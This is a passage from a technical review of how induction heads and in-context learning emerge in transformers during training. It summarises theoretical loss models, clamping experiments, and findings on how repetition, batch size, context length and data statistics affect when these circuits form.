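This factor is the fraction of the data on which memory provides no prediction or a wrong one. If 10% of tokens are rare and common tokens have an unusual partner 10% of the time, the factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the induction head initially learns at about a fifth of the speed it would if the factor were 1. With no rare tokens and no unusual partners, the factor is zero.

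Burstiness has the opposite effect. If the relevant pair appears b times in a context that contains many other pairs, the gradient for the induction head is about b times as large, because each copy contributes the same signal and the irrelevant pairs cancel out on average. Both results are approximations for large vocabularies and attention-only networks, but they agree with Reddy's account and make it quantitative.

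### What changes before the jump

The race explains which strategy wins, but not why ICL arrives so abruptly. To study this, Reddy trained mostly on sequences with new classes and random labels, where copying is the only solution. Accuracy first rose slowly and then jumped to nearly 100%. Reddy tracked four quantities, known as progress measures, along the way:

| Progress measure | Where | When it rises |
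|---|---|---|
| Probability that the predicted label is one of those in the context | output | slow phase |
| Total attention from the query to the labels in the context | second layer | slow phase |
| Attention from each token to the one before it | first layer | at the jump |
| Attention from the query to the correct label | second layer | at the jump |

The two measures that rise at the jump correspond to a previous-token head and an induction head. The network has neither during the slow phase, but it learns to guess among the eight labels in the context instead of all 32, which raises its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8.

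Reddy tested whether the slow phase helps the circuit form or just happens to come first. The test used a reduced model whose attention layers have only three adjustable numbers: the strength of previous-token attention, the strength of matching, and a preference for labels over items. Fixing the third number at zero stopped the query from shifting its attention towards labels in general. The jump still happened, so this shift isn't necessary for the jump.

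Reddy made guessing from the context useless by setting L = N = 8, so that every label appeared in every context exactly once. Only two of six runs then learned ICL, and the other four drifted slowly towards a worse solution. Learning to guess from the context therefore helps the induction head form, even though guessing isn't part of the circuit.

Removing the preference for labels leaves only two adjustable attention parameters, both in the induction circuit. Together with the classifier, this model still showed all the effects of class number, burstiness, variation and skew. This is strong evidence that ICL in the full network comes from an induction head.

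### Three nested steps in one loss

Reddy then wrote down an approximate loss for this circuit. Let s₁ be the strength of previous-token attention, s₂ the strength of matching, and s₃ how strongly the classifier favours a label whose vector it receives. With one copy of the query's class in the context,

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-z} + (L-N)\,e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = \frac{e^{y}-1}{e^{y}+2N}\,s_3, \qquad z' = \frac{e^{y}}{e^{y}+2N}\,s_3, \qquad y = s_2\,\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+N}$$

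The fraction in y is the share of the correct label's attention that goes to the item before it. y is the score the query then uses to pick out that label from the 2N other tokens. z is the correct label's lead over the N − 1 wrong labels in the context, and z′ is its lead over the L − N labels absent from the context. Each quantity is used to compute the next, which is why Reddy describes them as three nested logits.

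Take L = 32 and N = 8. Training starts with all three strengths at zero, so the loss is log(1 + 7 + 24) = log 32, or about 3.47, as for a random guess among all labels. The slope of the loss with respect to s₃ is

$$-\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)} = -\frac{24}{32 \times 17} \approx -0.044$$

At first, only s₃ can grow, because the slopes for s₁ and s₂ are exactly zero. Attending to the right label makes no difference while the classifier can't use that label, and attending to the previous token makes no difference while the model doesn't use the result for matching.

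As s₃ grows, the classifier rules out the 24 labels that are absent from the context, and the loss falls towards log 8, or about 2.08. This phase is slow because the query still spreads its attention evenly over 17 tokens, so the correct label makes up only 1/17 of what the classifier receives.

Meanwhile the slope for s₂ gets steeper as s₃ grows. While s₁ and s₂ are still zero, it goes from about −0.006 at s₃ = 1 to −0.10 at s₃ = 17. Once matching has begun, previous-token attention matters too. With s₁ = 0, only a ninth of a label's attention goes to the item before it, so y is s₂/9. As s₁ grows, y approaches s₂, and since y appears in an exponential, the query's attention quickly concentrates on the correct label. Improving each part makes the others more useful, and the loss drops from its plateau to almost zero, which Reddy compares to the network going over a cliff.

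When L = N, every label appears in the context, so the last term of the loss disappears and all three slopes are zero at the start. Near that point z is roughly s₂s₃/153, so the loss falls if s₂ and s₃ have the same sign. The network moves towards an induction head if both happen to be slightly positive, and towards the worse solution if both are slightly negative. The starting point is therefore a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in some directions and rises in others. This explains why only some runs succeeded. Reddy's full network also learned ICL reliably when L > N but not when L = N.

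Nguyen and Reddy found a similar dependence on a weak bias in the data. When two labels are distributed at random over the context, the correct one is slightly more likely to be in the majority, because the context always contains at least one copy of it. This tiny bias pushes w in the right direction. If every context contains both labels equally often, the bias vanishes, the starting point becomes a saddle point, and ICL is no longer guaranteed.

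Reddy's formula simplifies the process by leaving out the noise from the item vectors and using a single typical value for the number of tokens that compete for a label's attention. It also assumes the circuit's form, so it can't show that a network with thousands of weights will learn these three strengths.

### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues objected instead to the progress measures. Tracking a quantity through normal training shows when it changes, but not whether what it measures is slow to learn by itself or depends on something else being learned first. They therefore used a method called clamping. From the first training step, they replaced the output of one part of the circuit with what a perfect version would produce, then observed how the rest learned.

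Their task could be solved only by ICL because the labels were assigned at random in each sequence. A sequence had two labeled Omniglot characters, then a query that matched one of them. The data had 50 characters, with one drawing of each, and five labels. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLPs. Its loss stayed at log 2 for a while, which is Reddy's plateau of log N with N = 2, and then fell suddenly. Accuracy rose to 99.99%, and the network could also handle new characters and new pairs of labels.

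To see what clamping should reveal, Singh and colleagues first considered a toy problem with three vectors **a**, **b** and **c**, which have to reproduce the product of three target vectors:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j,k}\left(a_i^{*}b_j^{*}c_k^{*} - a_i b_j c_k\right)^2$$

When all three vectors are trained together, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly, because improving one vector helps little while the others are still wrong. When **b** and **c** are fixed at their targets, training **a** gives a smooth exponential curve. A plateau that remains after some parts are fixed is therefore a sign that the other parts still depend on each other.

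They applied this test to the real circuit:

| Perfect from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | whole circuit | plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| attention pattern of one previous-token head | everything else | almost unchanged |
| full output of the previous-token head | matching and copying | sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
| copying | previous-token head and matching | short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
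| previous-token head and copying | matching | close to exponential |
| previous-token head and matching | copying | smooth exponential |

From this they concluded that three interacting subcircuits cause the phase change: one is the previous-token head, one matches the query to keys in the induction head, and one copies the label to the output. These subcircuits correspond closely to Reddy's s₁, s₂ and s₃. Earlier accounts had focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

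Clamping also showed that progress measures can mislead. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from a normal run, inserted a perfect matching step into each, and measured the loss. By this measure, copying still seemed to emerge suddenly, although the clamped run showed that the model learns copying smoothly when matching already works.

Singh and colleagues first tried reusing trained first-layer weights from another run, but the second layer then learned much more slowly than it did with weights from a run that had the same initial weights. Runs with different initial weights store information in different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read. The researchers therefore clamped activations instead. Their clamp on the first layer, however, makes the task somewhat easier, because it keeps apart information that the residual stream normally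 mixes.

### How data properties shift the timing

After separating the subcircuits, Singh and colleagues tested which one each change in the data affected. More classes delayed the phase change by slowing the learning of matching but not copying, and more labels delayed it by slowing copying but not matching. This makes sense because telling more characters apart requires more precise matching, and reproducing more labels requires more precise copying. They suggest that a larger vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

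More classes delayed ICL in Singh and colleagues' networks, which could not memorise labels. This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that more classes favour ICL, because when a network can do either, more classes seem to slow memorising even more than ICL.

Extra heads speed up learning. All eight heads in the second layer of Singh and colleagues' network behaved to some degree like induction heads. The strongest head alone gave about 98% accuracy, as did the other seven together. When the researchers trained the network with only one working head in that layer, it still learned the task, whichever head they used, but later than the full network did.

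### The order in which the parts appear

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the previous-token head forms last in a simplified two-layer transformer, even though the induction head reads its output.

The items, labels and positions are fresh random vectors in every sequence, so there is nothing to memorise. If all weights start at zero, 19 numbers are enough to describe the network throughout training, whatever its size, because of symmetry in the data. In experiments, three of these numbers grew large, and those three matched Reddy's three strengths. When only those three could change, networks learned in nearly the same way but slightly faster.

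For a context with N pairs, Muşat and colleagues derived when each part reaches half strength:

| Part | Order of appearance | Time grows like |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the retrieved label | first | N |
| Matching in the second layer | second | N² |
| Previous-token attention in the first layer | third | N² |

The output part of an induction head forms first because even an untrained attention layer returns the average of everything in the context. This average includes the correct label, so passing it on reduces the loss a little. In a longer context, the correct label makes up a smaller share of the average, so this step is slower.

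For a similar reason, matching can begin before there is a proper previous-token head. An untrained first layer gives each label an average of all the tokens before it, including its own item. That item makes up a larger share of this average than of the averages at later labels, which include more tokens. The second layer can use this weak signal to match the query. Once matching and output are in place, the loss depends strongly on previous-token attention, which then develops quickly.

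For long contexts, the total time an induction head takes to form grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the number of pairs makes it take about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues hypothesize that burstiness might help by bringing related items closer together, in effect shortening the context. The 2026 paper by Musat and colleagues gives a different reason, which is that repeated pairs produce a larger gradient. The proof of the order assumes that the query always refers to the last pair and that all vectors are at right angles to each other.

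With more layers, where the circuit forms depends on chance. A three-layer network with one head per layer could build an induction circuit from layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. When Musat and colleagues varied two of the initial strengths, the pair that formed the circuit changed, often at a sharp boundary. The outcome depended on more than the initial strength of each pair's own parts. For example, a strong start for the pair in layers 2 and 3 could help the pair in layers 1 and 2, apparently by holding back the pair in layers 1 and 3.

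### Gradual progress behind a flat loss

If the parts grow before the loss drops, progress should be visible during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, saw this on a different task, in which a one-layer transformer had to add neighbouring numbers in a list. The share of attention that went to the correct positions climbed steadily from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the rise came while the loss barely moved. Meanwhile, the network had learned the easiest part of the task, the first output, which only requires copying.

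They also multiplied the attention weights on the correct positions during training. Multiplying them by 10 shortened the plateau, and multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. A network that started with the correct attention had no real plateau. Starting with a fully trained MLP or trained embeddings made little difference, so learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same bottleneck in Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints. They tested whether the models could complete a repeated sequence, using ten runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. The ability appeared suddenly, but at different times in different runs. Larger models tended to acquire it earlier. Some small models never acquired it, while all those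 with 160 or 410 million parameters did.

For each task, Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint without the ability and gave 16 of its heads the attention patterns from the next checkpoint. This recovered most of the missing performance. The patterns included those of a previous-token head and a copying head. Since they changed only where the heads attended, the rest of the model must already have been nearly ready to do the task. That fits Muşat and colleagues' finding that the output forms before the attention patterns, although the 16 heads were the ones with the largest effect on the prompt being tested.

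It seems that steady exposure to helpful text is enough for induction heads to form, and that the sudden jump comes from how the network learns. The sample-swapping experiments in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* showed that a sudden supply of such text doesn't explain the jump. The most influential samples were spread evenly over training, and the heads kept developing even when the researchers masked 95% of the samples during the jump.

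Softmax attention may also contribute to the suddenness, alongside the nesting of three parts. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) studied a single layer that only has to copy the previous token, and calculated which attention pattern best balances fit to the data against the network's prior biases. With ordinary softmax attention, which exponentiates match scores before converting them to shares, the best pattern switched abruptly from even attention to previous-token attention at about 300 training examples. With linear attention, which uses the scores directly, the pattern developed gradually. Training with a standard optimiser confirmed both results.

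The previous-token head may have a threshold of its own. Singh and colleagues' experiments don't rule this out, because their clamps isolated matching and copying but never the previous-token head alone. However, Lavie and colleagues' threshold concerns the amount of data, not the length of training. Softmax can't fully explain plateaus during training, since Gopalani and Hu's main experiments used linear attention and still had them.

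### When the data favours a positional shortcut

Instead of forming an induction head, a network can memorise labels, as described above, or learn where the answer usually appears. In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out which data lead to this positional shortcut.

In one task, a trigger token appears twice, and the network has to predict the token that followed it the first time (the answer). During training, ℓ irrelevant tokens come before the first trigger, and another ℓ come between the answer and the second trigger. With ℓ = 3, the second trigger is always at position 9 and the answer at position 5. The network can learn to look from position 9 to position 5 without checking what the tokens are. It then gets every training sequence right but fails when the two runs of irrelevant tokens differ in length.

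An induction head finds the answer in both cases. To see which solution wins, Kawata and colleagues analysed a one-layer transformer after a single large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. The shortcut needs a separate link for every length (9 to 5, 11 to 6, and so on), whereas the rule "attend to the token after the trigger" is the same for all lengths. Varying ℓ therefore splits up the shortcut but not the induction head. If q_ℓ is the probability of length ℓ in the training data, the strongest positional link relative to the induction link is

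$$R = \frac{\max_\ell \; q_\ell/\ell}{\sum_\ell q_\ell/\ell}$$

If ℓ can take only one length, R is 1. If ℓ is equally likely to be any length from 3 to 8, R is 0.27. Kawata and colleagues proved that the network generalises to unequal gaps when R is below one threshold and fails on some of them when R is above a second threshold. Both thresholds are proportional to 1/T, where T is the number of different trigger tokens. More triggers make the induction head harder to learn, because each trigger needs its own link and appears in fewer sequences.

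This is the opposite of the effect with memorised labels, where a greater variety of items favours ICL. The positional shortcut doesn't depend on which trigger appears, so more triggers don't make it harder. To discourage a shortcut, the data have to vary in the property the shortcut relies on, here the distance between the triggers.

Short sequences contribute most to the shortcut because of the division by ℓ. If the lengths start at 1, the range needed to avoid the shortcut grows exponentially with T. If they start at around T, a range of about T is enough, but longer sequences take more compute to process. Under Kawata and colleagues' assumptions, the solution that takes the least compute is to sample each length ℓ up to T with probability proportional to ℓ and leave out longer sequences.

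In experiments with the one-layer network, accuracy on unequal gaps rose as the range of lengths widened, and more triggers required a wider range. The theory predicts many of the network's errors, such as copying the token from where the answer would have been if the gaps were equal. A three-layer transformer with ordinary training showed the same trend, but the transition was less sharp.

The theory does not cover how a previous-token head forms, because each input vector in the one-layer network already contains the identity of the token before it. It also assumes that every position has its own fixed code, and Kawata and colleagues leave open which shortcuts arise when a model encodes relative distances instead. To prevent such shortcuts, Reddy had placed each sequence at a random point in a longer window, and Muşat and colleagues had drawn new position vectors for every sequence.

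## How repetition, batch size and context length set when induction heads appear

Interactions between the circuit's parts explain why induction heads appear suddenly, but not how long a network has to train first. Depending on the task and the training settings, it can take under a thousand weight updates or around a hundred thousand. Two groups have worked out formulas for this time, one from an artificial recall task and the other from language models trained on web text. The formulas seem to conflict on context length, because longer contexts delay induction heads in the recall task but make them appear earlier in the language models.

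### Learning where to attend

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, began with a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. The network receives n random vectors of d numbers each and has to output the last one multiplied by a fixed matrix. It has a single attention layer with one adjustable score per position, followed by one weight matrix. Training therefore has to find both which position matters and which matrix to apply to the vector there.

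Attention is even at the start, so the relevant vector makes up only 1/n of what the weight matrix receives. Let w be the strength of the correct matrix within the learned one, and Δa the lead of the relevant position's attention score over the others. Near the start of training,

$$\frac{dw}{dt} \approx \lambda\,(1+\Delta a), \qquad \frac{d\Delta a}{dt} \approx \lambda\,w, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{n\sqrt{d}}$$

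Both quantities start at zero. The output part (here w) has to grow before attention can, as in the analyses of the full induction circuit by Reddy and by Muşat and colleagues. Growth is slow because λ is small. Once w is above zero, w and Δa each make the other grow faster, so the loss stays almost flat for a long time and then drops sharply.

The plateau lasts roughly 1/λ, or n√d, apart from a logarithmic factor. Doubling the sequence length n or quadrupling the vector dimension d therefore roughly doubles its length. Simulations of this small network matched the formula almost exactly.

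Attention in this network depends only on position, unlike in a real transformer, so Zucchet and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers on a version of the task in which the relevant vector could be anywhere and carried a marker. The loss still plateaued and then dropped suddenly, but the length of the plateau now grew like n^0.80 · d^1.29. The exponents changed with the details of the task and especially with the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice for transformers, was up to almost 100 times faster than plain gradient descent on the hardest versions. The general relationship carries over to real transformers better than the exact exponents do.

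### Repetition within a context and across examples

Zucchet and colleagues studied two kinds of repetition common in text. A name can occur several times in one document, and a well-known person can be mentioned in many documents.

The Omniglot experiments call repetition within a context burstiness. If the relevant vector appears B times in the sequence, it receives B/n of the attention at the start of training instead of 1/n. Both growth rates are then B times larger, so the plateau is about 1/B as long. In the two-layer transformers, doubling B shortened the plateau by about 43%, somewhat less than the predicted half.

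Repetition across examples works less directly. With probability p, the experimenters replaced the relevant vector with one particular vector that stayed the same throughout training. The network quickly learns what to do with this vector, which makes it worthwhile to attend to the relevant position. Better attention then speeds up learning for all the other vectors as well. According to the theory, the plateau becomes shorter by the factor

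$$\sqrt{p^2 d + (1-p)^2}$$

If the special vector appears in 20% of sequences (p = 0.2) and d = 64, this factor is √(2.56 + 0.64), or about 1.8. With d = 256 it is 3.3. Repetition helps more with larger vectors because the network has more to learn about them before attention can improve. The simple network also left the plateau sooner when tested on data without the special vector, so the benefit extended beyond the repeated case.

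This advantage is temporary. Later in training, the network learns more slowly than it would have without repetition, because it sees less of everything else. More realistic networks can also overfit to the repeated items. Zucchet and colleagues conclude that networks learn attention patterns faster from less diverse data, but get better results from more diverse data if training lasts long enough.

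### The waiting time in associative recall

They then studied associative recall, a task that transformers typically solve with an induction head. Each sequence is a series of token pairs followed by a query, such as YI AX UR ZY CA Z. The query Z matches the first token of the pair ZY, so the answer is Y. The pairings change in every sequence, so the network can't memorise them.

Zucchet and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and measured how many updates they needed to reach 5% accuracy. With N_tokens different tokens in the vocabulary and N_pairs pairs in the context, the wait was close to

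$$T = 0.55 \cdot N_{\text{tokens}}^{0.79} \cdot N_{\text{pairs}}^{2.25}$$

Doubling the number of pairs multiplies the number of updates needed by 2^2.25, or about 4.8, while doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by only about 1.7. With a vocabulary of 256 tokens, the formula gives about 22,500 updates for 16 pairs and 107,000 for 32.

Context length has a much stronger effect here than in the single-layer task, where doubling the length only doubled the wait. Zucchet and colleagues suggest the reason is that an induction head needs two focused attention patterns, one in each of two layers, and each is harder to find in a longer context. They did not test this explanation, but the exponent of 2.25 is close to the exponent of 2 that Muşat and colleagues derived for a simplified induction circuit. In the trained networks, the previous-token pattern appeared only in the third layer and the matching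 pattern only in the fourth, and both rose together in a single jump.

Vocabulary size may have a smaller effect because the network only has to copy a token to the output, and its residual stream already does most of the copying. A larger vocabulary still delays induction heads, as Singh and colleagues suggested it would.

Baherwani and colleagues found further evidence that attention is the bottleneck. They trained transformers on cellular automata, which are rows of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbours. Longer rows multiplied the length of the plateau, but the effect disappeared when they intervened on the attention patterns.

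Repetition also made associative recall emerge sooner. Zucchet and colleagues either repeated the query's pair several times in the context or used two particular tokens as the query more often than others. They tested every network on data without repetition. Repetition within the context made the ability emerge up to about four times sooner, and repetition across examples made it emerge about twice as soon. This fits the idea that memorising and copying compete, since burstiness gives the induction head an early advantage.

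With too much repetition, however, some networks learned a different solution. Only the query's pair could repeat in a training sequence, so a network could often answer by picking the most frequent value, without matching the query to anything. That fails when no pair repeats. With a lot of repetition, accuracy on the test without repetition stayed low until late in training, when it began to rise. The researchers attribute this rise to the few training sequences that had no repetition.

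### Three manipulations in language models

A model can do well at associative recall only by looking up the answer, but a language model can predict many tokens from grammar or stored associations. Aoyama and colleagues therefore tested what determines when induction heads appear in language models. They trained GPT-2-style models with two layers and 50 million parameters on one billion tokens of English web text, and tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head.

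The experiments varied the batch size (the number of sequences the model processes for each weight update) and the context size (the length of each sequence in tokens). They also varied repetition by cutting the text into chunks and choosing how many chunks contained a repeated bigram, a pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs more than once. The chunks had to be short because almost any natural text of 1,024 tokens repeats some bigram.

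For each run, they fitted three straight segments to the score, one each for the flat start, the rise and the final plateau. The onset is the point where the rise begins, and the slope is the steepness of the rise.

| Change | Range | Onset, in updates | Slope of the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger batch | 4 to 512 sequences | earlier | no clear change |
| Longer context | 4 to 2,048 tokens | earlier | steeper |
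| More chunks with a repeated bigram | 30% to 100% | no clear change | steeper |

No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, or when only 30% of chunks contained a repeated bigram. A larger batch left weaker heads at the end of training, perhaps because training was limited to one billion tokens, so larger batches meant fewer updates.

Aoyama and colleagues conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when induction heads start to form, and that the rate of repetition affects only the slope. Longer contexts affect both the onset and the slope because they contain more tokens and more repeated bigrams. The evidence that repetition doesn't change the onset is weak, because it comes from seven runs in which more repetition tended to go with an earlier onset (rank correlation −0.64, p = 0.12).

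Zucchet and colleagues, by contrast, found that repetition makes the ability appear earlier. The two results are easier to reconcile given how each group measured timing. Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy reached 5%, and accuracy that rises more steeply reaches that level sooner, even if it starts rising at the same time.

### A formula for the onset

Aoyama and colleagues combined these runs with larger models of their own and six Pythia models, 35 in total, and fitted a formula for the onset. With batch size B and context size C, the number of updates U and the number of training tokens N before induction heads start to form are

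$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U \cdot B \cdot C = e^{13.26} \cdot B^{0.63} \cdot C^{0.38}$$

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Each update uses 16 × 1,024 = 16,384 tokens, so 2,800 updates use about 46 million tokens.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before induction heads appear by about 23%, but raises the number of tokens by 55% because each update uses twice as much text. Doubling the context length reduces the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%. Induction heads therefore appear after less text with smaller batches and shorter contexts, provided the contexts are long enough for the heads to form at all.

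The correlation between predicted and observed numbers of tokens was r = .986. This slightly overstates how well the formula predicts, because both numbers include the product B · C, which varied enormously between runs. On the harder test of predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained between 77% and 93% of the variance, depending on which models the researchers left out.

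They also repeated six configurations with three random seeds each:

| Batch size | Context size | Updates from the formula | Updates observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 |

The formula gets the order of magnitude right in every case, but it can be off by more than half. The largest error is at the longest context. The formula predicted that going from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens would reduce the number of updates by 35%, but the reduction was about 11%.

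In Aoyama and colleagues' fit, model size had no detectable effect on when induction heads appeared between 50 million and 7 billion parameters. This matches Olsson and colleagues' models, which went through the phase change at the same time, but fits less well with Baherwani and colleagues' Pythia runs, in which larger models tended to learn to copy earlier. Those runs included models below that range, so size may matter mainly for very small models. Baherwani and colleagues also measured what the whole model could do, which can lag behind what a single head attends to.

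Induction heads continue to form after the onset. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked them in three models with about a billion active parameters each, using ten saved checkpoints per model. In Pythia 1B, most of the final induction heads were in place by about 6 billion tokens, whereas Aoyama and colleagues' formula puts the onset at about 0.8 billion. The two numbers are compatible because Xu looked for a largely complete set of heads and had no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens.

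Xu found most of the heads in place at 23 billion tokens in OLMo 1B and at 20 billion in OLMoE, which both trained on a different collection of text. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed much earlier. The set of heads also kept changing. Of all the heads in the early or final set, only about a third were in both.

Models that form induction heads earlier don't necessarily end up better. Aoyama and colleagues compared the final loss of models trained on one billion tokens, testing them all on chunks of 64 tokens so that none benefited from a longer context. With a context size of 1,024, increasing the batch size up to 64 made induction heads appear earlier and lowered the final loss. Increasing it beyond 64 made them appear slightly earlier still, but raised the loss. Their explanation is that once batches are very large, enlarging them further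 improves each update very little, while the model gets fewer updates from the same amount of text.

### Why longer contexts have opposite effects

Doubling the number of pairs in associative recall makes induction heads take nearly five times as many updates to form, but doubling the context length in Aoyama and colleagues' language models makes them take about a third fewer. Part of this disagreement comes from counting updates rather than training tokens. Measured in tokens, longer contexts delay induction heads in both cases. Each doubling increases the tokens needed by about 30% in the language models and multiplies them by more than nine in associative recall.

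Aoyama and colleagues distinguish three effects of a longer context. It gives the model more tokens to learn from in each update and contains more repeated bigrams, both of which make induction heads form sooner. It also contains more distractors, which make the right earlier token harder to find and so delay the heads' formation.

Associative recall isolates the slowing effect of longer sequences, because each sequence contains only one query and gives the network one answer to learn from, whatever its length. Unless the experimenters add repetition, the query's pair appears once, and a longer sequence adds more irrelevant pairs around it. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of predictions and more than doubles the chances to copy something.

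If this explanation is right, longer contexts should eventually stop helping, because each extra token improves an update less and repetition grows more slowly in longer texts, while the number of distractors keeps rising. Consistent with this, the step from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens saved far fewer updates than the formula predicts. In runs with a batch size of 128 and contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, induction heads seemed to form later again at the longest contexts. Aoyama and colleagues don't know whether this reversal is systematic or whether distractors cause it. The formula may therefore hold only up to moderate context lengths.

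### Frequency and reliability of repetition

The experiment on repetition did not distinguish a chunk with one repeated bigram from a chunk with twenty. To measure repetition more finely, Aoyama and colleagues defined two quantities. Frequency, or P_A, is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability, or P_B, is how often such a repeated token is followed by the same token as before.

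In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens (the second A, B, E and F) repeat earlier ones, so the frequency is 0.4. The second A is again followed by B and the second E by F, but the second B is followed by E instead of C, and nothing follows the second F. Two of the four repeated tokens are therefore reliable, so the reliability is 0.5. An induction head can make a prediction whenever a token recurs, and reliability determines how often that prediction is right.

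The researchers generated artificial text from the bigram statistics of web text, with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens and sequences of 64 tokens. The first half of each sequence contained no repeated tokens, and they controlled frequency and reliability in the second half. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

The grid divided fairly cleanly into models with induction heads and models without. At a frequency of 0.1, heads formed when reliability was 0.3 or higher. At a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even when 90% of the tokens were repeats. The number of repetitions alone doesn't decide whether heads form, because repeated bigrams make up 3% of the text both at a frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.3 and at a frequency of 0.3 with a reliability of 0.1, but heads formed only in the first case.

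Aoyama and colleagues fitted a smooth formula to the highest prefix-matching score in each model:

$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(4.299\,(0.472 \ln P_A + 1.251 \ln P_B + 2.322)\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Reliability has more than two and a half times the weight of frequency (1.251 against 0.472). Setting the score to 0.5 gives the boundary between models with and without strong induction heads:

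$$P_B = 0.156 \cdot P_A^{-0.378}$$

If 1% of tokens are repeats, the formula requires a reliability of about 0.89. At 10% it requires 0.37, and at 90% it requires 0.16. The required reliability stays above 0.156 even if every token is a repeat, which explains why a reliability of 0.1 was never enough.

The fit is good, with a typical error of about 0.14 on the scale from 0 to 1. But at a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, for example, the fit gives a score of only 0.24, even though induction heads formed. Each grid cell is a single run, so the true boundary could lie slightly to either side.

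### Repetition in natural text

Aoyama and colleagues also measured both quantities in real text. The table gives averages for CC-100, the web text they trained their models on, and for The Pile, a mixed collection that includes books, code and academic papers.

| Length of text, in tokens | CC-100: frequency | CC-100: reliability | The Pile: frequency | The Pile: reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
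| 16 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 1,024 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

Both quantities rise with the length of the text, which helps explain why the heads rose more steeply with longer contexts and why they did not form with contexts of 16 tokens. Both also depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokenizer with a smaller vocabulary splits more words into pieces, and those pieces tend to recur together. In 64-token stretches of CC-100, reliability was 0.09 with T5's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and 0.06 with Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000.

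The averages for CC-100 don't fit the boundary from the artificial text. At 1,024 tokens, a frequency of 0.46 should require a reliability of about 0.21, but CC-100's is only 0.14. Yet models trained on CC-100 at that context size still formed strong induction heads. This may be because repetition in natural text is uneven. A repeated first name is often followed by the same surname, whereas "the" is usually followed by a different word each time. A model could learn to copy from the reliable words even if the average reliability is low. The artificial text applied the same rates to every token, and Aoyama and colleagues leave open whether that represents language realistically. The boundary is therefore better evidence for the relative importance of frequency and reliability than for the exact amount of repetition needed in a real corpus.

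### Word order, categories and Zipfian frequencies

The artificial text still kept other properties of language through its bigram statistics. To separate the effects of these properties from those of repetition, Aoyama and colleagues built nine synthetic languages that differed in three ways.

One property was local dependency, meaning that the current token affects which token is likely to come next. Without it, each token is drawn independently from the same distribution. Another was whether tokens fell into categories, like nouns and verbs, whose members tended to be followed by similar tokens. The last was the overall distribution of token frequencies, which was uniform, Gaussian or Zipfian. Categories of this kind require local dependency, so only nine of the twelve combinations are possible.

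The researchers generated text from each language at three levels of repetition:

| Type of language | P_A = 0.1, P_B = 0.1 | P_A = 0.1, P_B = 0.3 | P_A = 0.9, P_B = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local dependency and categories | no heads | heads only with Zipfian frequencies | heads |
| Local dependency, no categories | no heads | no heads | heads |
| Neither | no heads | no heads | no heads |

No language produced induction heads with very little repetition, and every language with local dependency produced them with a lot of it. Categories and frequencies made a difference only near the boundary between these outcomes, where only the language with local dependency, categories and Zipfian frequencies produced heads.

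Zipfian frequencies thus matter less here than in the Omniglot experiments. But Aoyama and colleagues measured only whether the heads formed, not what the models had memorised, so skewed frequencies could still affect the balance between ICL and IWL even when they don't affect the heads.

### Where the measures disagree

The result for languages without local dependency depends on using the prefix-matching score as the measure. Aoyama and colleagues also measured how much each head's output raised the logit of the correct token, and how well the model completed repeated sequences. By these measures, some models trained on highly repetitive text behaved as if they had induction heads, even when the language had no local dependency.

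Such text isn't truly random, because forcing bigrams to repeat makes each token depend on earlier ones, whatever the underlying language. That explains why a model would learn to copy, but not why the heads that help it copy have low prefix-matching scores. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these heads may use another mechanism, but have not identified it.

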